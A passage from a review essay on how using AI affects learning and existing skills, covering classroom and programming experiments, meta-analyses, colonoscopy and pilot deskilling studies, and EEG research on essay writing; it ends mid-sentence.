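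*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) counts both retrieval and error correction among the desirable difficulties. A chatbot that prints "2x − 3y + 13 = 0" removes all four steps, so the student recalls nothing and has no mistakes to correct. She could still learn by studying a worked solution closely, but she can also copy the last line.

### A plain chatbot and a tutor

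The exercise comes from the best-known experiment on this question, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). In autumn 2023, the researchers ran four 90-minute sessions in about 50 classes, with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, and students worked on practice problems, then took a closed-book exam without AI. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

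During practice, some classes had only textbooks and notes, some had laptops with a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had laptops with a tutor built on the same model. The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, but the school places students in ordinary classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

| | Textbook and notes | Plain chatbot | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
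| Average practice score | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Change from the textbook group | – | +48% | +127% |
| Average exam score | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |
| Change from the textbook group | – | −17% | −1% |

The 17% fall is from a low starting point, and amounts to 5.4 points out of 100 for students who had used the plain chatbot, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. The tutor group's exam score was about the same as the textbook group's, and the true difference probably lies between 3 points lower and 2 points higher. The tutor seems to have prevented the harm, but the students who used it learned no more than students with a textbook, even though they did more than twice as well in practice.

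An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the tutor's instructions. The tutor was never to give the full solution. It was to ask what the student had done so far before helping, and to begin with the smallest useful hint. If a student typed only the right answer, the tutor was to confirm it and ask for an explanation. Teachers also wrote out the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes students were likely to make. For the exercise on parallel lines, the tutor was to warn any student who gave the slope as 2 that the equation was not in the form that shows the slope directly.

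The tutor therefore differed from the plain chatbot in two ways. It withheld answers, and it had reliable information. The reliable information mattered in 2023 because the plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems.

Bastani and colleagues nonetheless believe that copying caused most of the drop in exam scores. The most common message students sent to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's logical errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. If students had studied the faulty solutions, one would expect their misunderstandings to reappear there. The estimates are imprecise, however, and taken at face value they imply that the chatbot's errors caused a little over a third of the drop and other factors caused the rest. Current models make far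 fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove the harm from errors but make copying more rewarding.

The students did not notice the effect on their learning. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought it had improved their exam results.

### Engineers and an unfamiliar library

Adults who already have a related skill can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers completed two coding tasks with Trio as quickly as they could. Half the engineers had an AI assistant, and the other half had only documentation and web search. They all then took a quiz on what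 they had learned.

Engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower, not "17% lower" as news reports often said. The "17%" in the Turkish experiment refers to a much smaller effect, 0.19 standard deviations for the students compared with 0.74 for the engineers. Because the study included only 52 engineers, the true gap for them could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

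The AI group saved little time in return. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives average times of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that engineers without AI ran into three times as many errors during the tasks, including errors specific to Trio that the quiz later covered. This is the clearest sign in either experiment that people learn by making and fixing mistakes.

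Some engineers used AI and still learned. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026). Those who had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood the result had the highest average, 86%, and took 24 minutes, about as long as everyone else. But the AI group had only about 26 members, who used it in several different ways, so each average depends on a handful of people. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so the comparison has the same selection problem as Liu and colleagues' experiments.

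### Trials that take the AI away for the test

These two widely cited experiments are not typical. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found 14 randomised experiments, including the Turkish one, that gave only some students AI while they learned and then tested everyone without it. On average, AI raised test scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 58th percentile. This gain is as large as the fall in the Turkish classes.

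| Selected trials | Students | Effect on the test without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Dental students in Wuhan, a week of training videos plus ChatGPT | 187 | +0.67 |
| Economics students in Berlin, AI tutor at any time | 334 in all groups | +0.34 |
| The same, AI tutor only after ten minutes of reading | | +0.13, not significant |
| Mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, eight weeks with Gemini's Guided Learning | 1,423 | +0.26 |
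| English practice with a chatbot in Nigeria | 759 | +0.24 |
| Esperanto lesson in Nottingham, unrestricted ChatGPT | 572 in all groups | +0.04, not significant |
| Programming course in Munich, unrestricted ChatGPT | 275 in all groups | −0.01, not significant |
| Mathematics classes in Turkey, plain chatbot | 839 in all groups | −0.19 |

The average combines very different kinds of help. In Nigeria, teachers guided the after-school sessions, so the gains may not all be due to the chatbot. Some of the largest gains come from small trials in medical and dental schools. The survey also excluded studies of working professionals and general online participants, which removed two of the best-known negative results, from Shen and Tamkin and from Liu and colleagues. It does not include a trial by Barcaui that Fan describes, in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who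 had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

The Berlin trial, by Fischer and colleagues, is the hardest to reconcile with adding friction. Students read two excerpts from a microeconomics textbook and then took a 25-question exam, with a reward for doing well. Those who could use an AI tutor throughout did better than those who had only the textbook. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor had a smaller advantage over the textbook-only group, too small to distinguish from zero. This counts against the assumption that making learners wait will help them, though it doesn't prove that the wait did harm, since the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

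Unrestricted help may have worked in Berlin and not in Turkey because the tasks differed. The Turkish students had exercises with a final answer they could copy, while the Berlin students had to understand a text, which left less for a chatbot to do for them. Like the Turkish study, the Nottingham trial by Franco and colleagues included practice questions, and students with AI attempted fewer of them.

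AI tutoring can also match human tutoring. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, to a human tutor, an AI tutor or no tutor. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the final one. The two produced equivalent gains.

### An essay with ChatGPT, and a test a week later

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own trial, with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. The researchers allowed a random selection of students to use AI, and about 70% of those did. Everyone then took a short test without AI. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. On a longer, unannounced test a week later, the AI group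 was still 3.9 points ahead, although this difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.068).

Cheating may explain part of the first result. Students who had just used AI were more likely to cheat on the test that followed, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain roughly in half, from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody appears to have cheated a week later, so the second result, though smaller, is less likely to be distorted by cheating.

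The students with AI spent slightly less time writing and more time reading and searching. According to their chat logs, 61% of those who used ChatGPT worked with it, for example by asking for explanations. Another 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. Students who had it do the work handed in much better essays, by 1.5 standard deviations, but this advantage was gone when they wrote another essay without AI a week later. They also scored lower on the second test than students who had never had AI, while those who had asked for explanations scored higher.

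This fits the results from the engineers, but the evidence is weak. The group that had AI do the work contained only seven students, and their lower test scores could easily be due to chance. How the students were sorted is also debatable, because a research assistant found seven such students in the logs and an AI model found 18 in the same logs.

The trial's main limitation is that both groups spent about the same time on the task, roughly 33 minutes, in a laboratory where they had little else to do. At home, students who finish early may stop studying. Contractor and Reyes describe research by Strömberg and colleagues on Chinese secondary students, in which AI users scored lower on exams. The lower scores were concentrated among the AI users who finished their homework fastest, while those who spent as long on it as other students scored just as well.

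### When the test allows AI

Many studies report larger gains because they let students use the AI during the test. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 11 results from 10 studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants. On average, students who had learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in exams, but the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so there is no reliable gain. The results differ greatly by type of exam.

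| Exam | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI allowed | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| AI allowed for the group that had learned with it | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |

Suppose two groups of students could each solve half the exam problems alone, and an AI raises anyone's score to 80%. If only the group that practised with AI may use it in the exam, that group scores 30 points higher although neither group learned more, and it would still score higher if it had learned less. The second row of the table therefore compares students using AI with students working alone.

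Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of an earlier meta-analysis of 69 studies in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*. That meta-analysis found that ChatGPT and similar tools improved academic performance by 0.7 standard deviations, close to the 0.76 in the table. They argue that this gain probably reflects success on the task at hand more than learning.

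An exam with AI is still a reasonable way to predict how someone will do in a job where the tool is always available. But both the people who learned with AI and the people who learned without it should have it in the exam. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the first group uses AI any better than the second group would after starting to use it the day before.

The confidence interval for programming exams without AI overlaps with the one for the average gain of 0.19 in Contractor and Reyes's survey, so the two results don't contradict each other. Six of the ten programming studies were also not fully randomised. Together, the two reviews suggest that the average effect on unassisted skill is between zero and a modest gain, and that it varies widely between settings.

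### Programming contests without AI

Few experiments last longer than a term. Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces does not supervise its users or enforce any ban on AI. Some users also reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which supervise contestants in person. Both competitions and their qualifying rounds prohibit AI.

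The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looks for possible signs of it. Someone who gets code from a chatbot should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts, and make fewer quick corrections. Yao combines these habits into one measure. Among users who had not reached either contest, those who scored one standard deviation higher on it after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, which is 6% of the average gain. Among those who had reached one, the link was weaker and not significant. Among newer users who reached the collegiate contest, those whose practice had shifted further towards this AI-like pattern were on teams that scored slightly higher (p = 0.055).

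Yao interprets this as screening. Some people let AI replace their practice and others use it to practise better, and their records on the website look alike. Contests without AI keep out most of the first group, so AI-like practice is more often a sign of good use among those who qualify.

The data have other possible explanations. Good programmers also solve problems on the first attempt, so the measure partly captures skill. The shift towards AI-like practice also doesn't closely match the release date of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant. Selection could hide harm even if AI-like practice hurt everyone equally, because people who relied on AI and still qualified would need to be unusually talented. The comparison with people who joined before these tools existed helps somewhat, since the link with team scores was weaker for them. The study gives a good reason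 to test people without AI, but it can't show how much AI helped or harmed any of them.

### Learning that usage data cannot show

Codeforces is unusual because it records both how people practise and how well they perform in contests. AI companies have far more data on how people use chatbots, but no such results. Fan expresses the problem in a simple formula. If K₀ is what a person can do without help before a period of using AI, and K₁ is what they can do without help afterwards, then

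learning = K₁ − K₀

A company's records contain the essay or code a person produced with AI, so they don't measure K₀ or K₁. Experiments can measure both, but in at most about 1,000 people at a time, mostly students. The largest collections of conversations come mainly from skilled workers using abilities they already have.

Anthropic classified 574,740 conversations between students and Claude, and nearly half were "direct", meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further exchange. When a student asks for a finished solution, the conversation doesn't show whether they copied it or spent an hour studying it, and reading more conversations wouldn't change that.

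*Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform with built-in tests. According to Fan's summary, after ChatGPT's release students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and their scores fell on later supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. These results are consistent with students letting AI do the work, although other things also changed over those years. Rismanchian, one of the researchers, told FutureEd that the same could be happening in writing and science.

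Fan proposes linking people's chatbot records, with their consent, to separate tests taken without AI, while randomly varying whether the chatbot gives answers, hints or feedback. Until someone does this, we have no sound basis for saying that AI is making students as a whole better or worse at anything.

### Who does the reasoning

How much people learn with AI depends heavily on which part of the work they still do. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards different uses of the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, which used methods such as written advice, structured prompts and a requirement to take notes. In four of them, students steered towards doing their own thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In one of the other two, a tutor that guided students was no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In the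 other, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores.

These figures compare guided with unguided use of AI, so they don't show that guided use is better than having no AI. In Turkey, guided use was only as good as a textbook. Guidance may also need to be part of a structured program. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found the most promising results when an AI tutor was part of a mathematics program that required students to master one type of exercise before moving on. Even then, the gains on a delayed test were only marginally significant and were mostly on material the students had practised.

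AI can also help learners by judging what they do. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. Chess is an older example. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer took the opponent's place, so players still had to find their own moves.

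### Prior skill

Someone who knows a field can judge an AI's draft and learn by comparing it with what they know, but a beginner may know too little to do this. Yao describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues that partly supports this. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had drafted with AI outperformed those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but more of them did either poorly or well. Some may have learned from the AI's drafts while others relied on it to do the work.

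Other results fit this account less well. Bastani and colleagues planned in advance to test whether the effects differed between kinds of students, and found little sign that they did. Cruces and colleagues found a small lasting benefit for less educated adults, the opposite of what the account would predict. The engineers learned less about Trio even though they had at least a year of experience with Python. The effect probably depends on whether a person knows enough about the particular task to notice when an answer should be questioned, but none of these experiments measured that directly.

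### Reasons to learn

People also need a reason to do the work. Contractor and Reyes model a student who values both a good essay and the knowledge gained from writing it, but dislikes effort. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how AI changes the choice. Suppose the student's own essay is worth 4 to her and takes 3 of effort, and the knowledge is worth k. An AI can write an essay worth 5 with no effort, but she learns nothing from it. She does the work herself if

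4 + k − 3 > 5

which means k must be greater than 4. Before AI, her alternative was to hand in nothing, worth 0. She would then have done the work even if she cared nothing for the knowledge, since 4 − 3 is still greater than 0. Students who wanted only the grade used to learn anyway because there was no other way to get it.

The Turkish classes fit this model. Practice scores counted towards the final grade, so students could raise their grades by copying answers. In the Berlin trial, the reward depended on an exam without AI. Changing what counts towards the grade might therefore help learning as much as changing the chatbot. Yao cites a 2026 suggestion by a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that teachers could allow unrestricted AI on assignments if the main assessment prohibits it.

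But this works only if students can tell when they are learning. The Turkish students who had copied from the plain chatbot did not realise that doing so had harmed their learning. At Middlebury, students who had worked without AI guessed that using it would have raised their score on the final test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.0 points, close to the actual effect.

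## Loss of established skills and of general thinking ability

People who learned a skill long before they had AI can still lose it if they stop using it. If the foundation manager has judged grants for 20 years and then lets a chatbot do it for two, she may find it harder to weigh one application against another. Some people fear that she will also get worse at remembering, concentrating and reasoning in general. That claim needs separate evidence, because a person can lose one skill without a decline in general thinking ability.

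Most of the evidence on lost skills comes from doctors and pilots, and it is mixed. There is hardly any direct evidence on the loss of general thinking ability.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

In a US survey reported in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Much of this concern stems from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the large bowel). In late 2021, the centres introduced a non-generative AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

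Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. Patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so a real fall of this size would matter.

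The researchers suspect that regular use of the AI left doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. That is different from losing a skill through lack of use, and these doctors were still practising. They carried out every examination themselves and did nearly half of the later ones without AI. A doctor who is used to AI help may look less carefully without having lost the ability to look carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammogram experiment that fits this explanation, in which readers detected less when they expected computer support.

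### What else changed in the Polish centres

The comparison is observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. In January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Some of these replaced screening examinations, so doctors' total workload may not have risen as much, but their mix of patients may have changed. The records lack the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, and they don't include how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

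The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than before they had any AI. In a randomised trial, the same system raised detection by about a fifth. If it helped that much in Poland, doctors with unchanged skills would have found adenomas in about 21% of the later patients without it (25.3 ÷ 1.2). The actual rate was 22.4%. On this reading, detection fell because the later patients had fewer adenomas.

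Budzyń and colleagues suggest the opposite interpretation of the same figures, that AI looks good in trials partly because doctors who are used to it do worse without it in the comparison group. The Polish data can't show whether this is right, and the difference between examinations with and without AI in the second period could be due to chance.

The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's drop could be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the later examinations without AI but account for about two thirds of the shortfall in detections. Their initial rate was unusually high, and such rates tend to fall back towards the average. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this tendency may explain the large falls at the centres that started with the highest rates.

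Critics also object that doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to explain if they had lost skill (summarised in Margondai and colleagues, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*). This objection is weaker than it sounds because advanced adenomas are rare, at about six per 100 examinations, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half.

### After the AI is removed

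*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of how doctors perform colonoscopies after AI is withdrawn. Thirteen doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and the analysis covered 5,013 examinations. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

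| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after using it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| AI in use on other days during the last measurement? | Yes | No | No |

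Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination, because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few of the later examinations.

Pedersen and colleagues think the last row of the table may explain the conflict with the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the Polish decline was real, it may have been a temporary effect that wears off once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a loss of skill.

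Other explanations are possible. The AI never improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it much. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show a decline in finding small ones. With only six experienced doctors, the trial can't rule out a moderate loss, since its confidence interval for them is compatible with a final rate anywhere from about 23% to 31%.

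The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning. An average of about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first and third phases. If they would normally have improved in that time, an unchanged result could mean that they missed some learning. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem for a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. Doctors who already detected many adenomas improved faster than before, but they might have done so without it.

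All these studies cover at most a few years, and the doctors in them kept performing colonoscopies throughout. A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, described by Scientific American, comes closer to showing the effects of complete disuse. A group of accountants had used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than ten years. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

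### What pilots forget

Aviation researchers have studied skill loss for much longer. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

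Airline pilots, by contrast, fly constantly but let automation do much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours each on average, but only two said they ever practised with all the main automatic systems off. Even so, the pilots' scanning and control skills were mostly intact.

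The pilots had more trouble when they had to do the thinking the automation usually did. None had kept up the older method of navigating by radio beacons, in which the pilot has to follow the aircraft's progress and reset the equipment at each point on the route. When they navigated this way, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew by hand along a route the computer was tracking, they missed 5 of 48 during the same kind of descent, by an average of 732 feet. Errors of several thousand feet suggest that the pilots lost track of what to do next, since clumsy flying would produce smaller errors. They also had difficulty recognising instrument failures after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings.

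Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew without any automatic guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. This suggests that supervising a machine may preserve some skill if the supervisor follows what it is doing. But the study had no comparison group of pilots who had kept practising, so it can't show how much skill the pilots had lost.

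Hand-eye skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, who had to land by hand using only basic instrument readings. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. These findings are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large errors, such as being more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while this test also detected small ones.

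Pilots may not notice their skills declining. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but on all five they performed below the standard required for a US airline licence. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots also avoid practising manual flying on real flights because they fear triggering alerts in the systems that monitor flight data.

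The manager would probably keep her typing and formatting skills, which are the equivalent of handling the controls. The skill at risk is knowing what to look for in a budget and what to check next. She could keep more of that skill by forming her own view of each application while the chatbot works, but the chatbot doesn't require her to.

### Doctors who train with AI

Experienced doctors and pilots learned their work before the automation arrived, but current medical students may not. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) describes a proposal by Ke, Nan Liu and colleagues that never-skilling, or failing to acquire a skill in the first place, can happen in three ways. A student may never learn to reason through a case because the AI supplies the diagnosis, may never learn when to trust the AI and when to check it, or may never develop a habit of monitoring their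 own reasoning and noticing uncertainty. The second and third are a particular problem for hospitals that rely on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* explains that Ke and colleagues draw on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a beginner becomes useless or even distracting to someone who already understands the subject. The same tool can therefore have different effects at different stages of training. But a doctor's expertise also varies by subject. A cardiologist with decades of experience may be close to a beginner when a patient has a rare skin disease, and could fail to learn about it for the same reason a student would.

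Some AI systems also teach mistakes, a problem medical writers call mis-skilling. A student who accepts a wrong explanation may become confident in it, which can be worse than knowing nothing.

These are plausible risks, but few studies have tested them. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. Trainees and other less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI, but the review does not establish how training with AI affects what they can do alone. The Norwegian trial comes closest to an answer, but only a partial one. Even its least experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and someone who trained with AI from the first day might do worse.

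Teachers therefore disagree about when to introduce AI. Liu wants students to show that they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool, and then to find and correct its errors. Laurah Turner of the University of Cincinnati, whose college uses AI exercises from the first year, argues that AI can build skill if it makes students do the thinking. Turner told Cottingham that researchers have not yet done the studies needed to compare these approaches.

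### Brain activity while writing an essay

The most famous evidence that AI harms thinking in general is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), an experiment in which 54 people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine, or with no tools. While they wrote, the researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and estimated connectivity, meaning how closely the signals from different parts of the brain were related.

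According to Margondai and colleagues' summary of the results, connectivity was lower in people who had more outside help. Those who used the language model felt the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83% of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

Lower brain activity during a task isn't evidence of lasting harm. People whose essays are partly written by an AI have less to do, so one would expect less brain activity. Similarly, someone who takes the lift has a slower pulse than someone who climbs the stairs, but this doesn't mean the lift has weakened their heart. To find out whether it had, a researcher would need to have both people climb the stairs some months later.

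More connectivity is not necessarily better, either. People often put more effort into a task when they are bad at it, and practice can let them perform just as well with less effort. Even a lasting drop in connectivity would therefore be ambiguous unless the person also wrote or reasoned worse.

The writers' difficulty quoting their essays can also be explained simply, since people remember sentences better if they composed them, and many of these sentences came from the AI. The difficulty does show that the writers had taken in little of their own essays, which would matter if they had to defend the argument. Cash and colleagues found a similar result when people learned about a topic from either an AI or Google, then advised a friend without using either. The AI group learned less and gave shorter, less helpful advice. People in both experiments failed to retain particular information,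 but neither experiment tested whether they had become worse at retaining information in general.

Kosmyna and colleagues looked for effects that outlast the use of AI. In a fourth session, those who had used the language model wrote without it, and those who had written unaided got to use it. The former AI users showed weaker connectivity in some frequency bands than people who were used to writing unaided. But only 18 of the 54 participants took part in this session, so only about nine people switched in each direction. The comparison also can't separate loss of ability from lack of practice, because the former AI users were writing their first unaided essay of the experiment, while the unaided group had already written three.

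The paper had not been peer-reviewed when Margondai and colleagues assessed it, and they treat it as suggestive at most. A published comment by Kohrs and colleagues (2026) documents problems with its analysis and reporting. "Suggestive" seems fair for the findings on effort and memory for the essay, but the paper provides almost no evidence about lasting damage.

### How stable basic abilities are

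Cash and colleagues argue that basic abilities are resilient. They base this on the narrow effects of cognitive training, such as memory exercises. According to a review they cite, when training does help more widely, it seems to work mainly by teaching people to use their mental capacity more efficiently, not by increasing it.

This argument has a gap, because an ability that is hard to raise might still be lowered. Extra vitamin C does little for someone who is already well nourished, but going without it causes scurvy. Training programmes are also usually short, whereas people may use AI for decades.

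Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling, unlike a few weeks of memory exercises, does seem to raise general ability. A 2018 meta-analysis by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, which they cite, estimated the gain at roughly 1 to 5 IQ points for each additional year of schooling. If these gains come from years of reading, calculating and constructing arguments, children who hand much of that work to AI might gain less. No study has tested this, and doing so would take years.

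The argument that general thinking ability is resilient is more convincing for adults. A manager who delegates her letters to AI still has to follow meetings, remember what people told her and plan her week, so she keeps using her memory and attention. Frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking in Gerlich's survey, but it measured people only once, so it can't show whether their thinking had declined.

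### Evidence from earlier technology

Earlier warnings about technology and memory have a poor record. In 2011, Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up. Margondai and colleagues note that parts of this result have repeatedly failed to replicate.

The largest body of evidence on everyday technology suggests a cognitive benefit. Benge and Scullin (2025) combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. They contrast the popular fear of "digital dementia" with the idea of a "technological reserve", in which technology helps people stay mentally capable.

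The link between technology use and lower rates of dementia could arise because people whose memory is failing give up computers and phones. Wealth and education may also make people more likely to use technology and less likely to develop dementia. Even if technology does protect older people, it may do so because it is demanding. Someone who learns to use a computer at 60 has to master unfamiliar menus and remember passwords, and may use it to stay in touch with friends. A chatbot that writes their emails removes some of that effort. These studies compare people who use technology with people who don't, so they provide little evidence about what happens when people who already use computers all day start delegating their reasoning to AI.

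Research on satellite navigation provides some evidence of harm. Margondai and colleagues cite a study by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) in which habitual users had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. But the follow-up had only 13 participants, and the researchers did not assign how much they used navigation. Spatial memory also lies somewhere between a skill and a basic ability, so even a solid result would not show that reasoning or attention declines.

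How well evidence from earlier tools applies to generative AI depends on how much work those tools left to the user. The polyp detector left the doctor to do the whole examination, so the Norwegian result gives little reassurance about people who have a chatbot do an entire task. Cockpit automation is a closer comparison, because pilots supervise a system that navigates for them. But airlines choose the automation and procedures that pilots use, while most chatbot users can choose to do a task themselves at any time.

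Unlike an autopilot, a chatbot can also pass on skill. Riva and colleagues describe a generative AI assistant that was introduced to 5,172 customer-support agents and raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. The agents kept part of this gain during outages. The assistant had learned from the messages of the best agents, and the others apparently picked up some of their methods by using it. This result is at least as relevant to generative AI as the one from three months of exposure to a polyp detector, and it suggests a gain in skill rather than a loss.

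Generative AI differs from earlier tools most clearly in its range. Satellite navigation can weaken only one kind of skill, but the same chatbot can take over writing, planning, summarising and arguing. Even if each loss is as narrow as Cash and colleagues expect, a person could lose several skills at once. If the manager stopped writing letters, reading budgets and preparing for board meetings, her colleagues might conclude that her general thinking ability was declining, even though she would do as well as ever on a test of memory or attention. The remedy would also differ from that for a general decline, because she could practise those tasks again, and people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

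## Asking people to judge before they accept an answer

A manager who is still skilled at judging grants gains nothing from that skill if she signs the chatbot's letter without judging the grant herself. Designers have tried to get people to use their own judgement at that point, either by showing them the AI's reasons or by making them think before they can accept an answer.

### When explanations help

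In many experiments, explaining an AI's answers has left overreliance unchanged or increased it, even though seeing the AI's reasons should help people notice when they are bad. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and don't evaluate what it says. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate a model's answers were. Higher scores don't show that people are evaluating the explanations, because if an AI is more accurate than its users, an explanation that simply makes them trust it more will raise their scores.

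Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh up, often without realising it, whether checking is worth the effort. In a simplified version of their account, checking pays when

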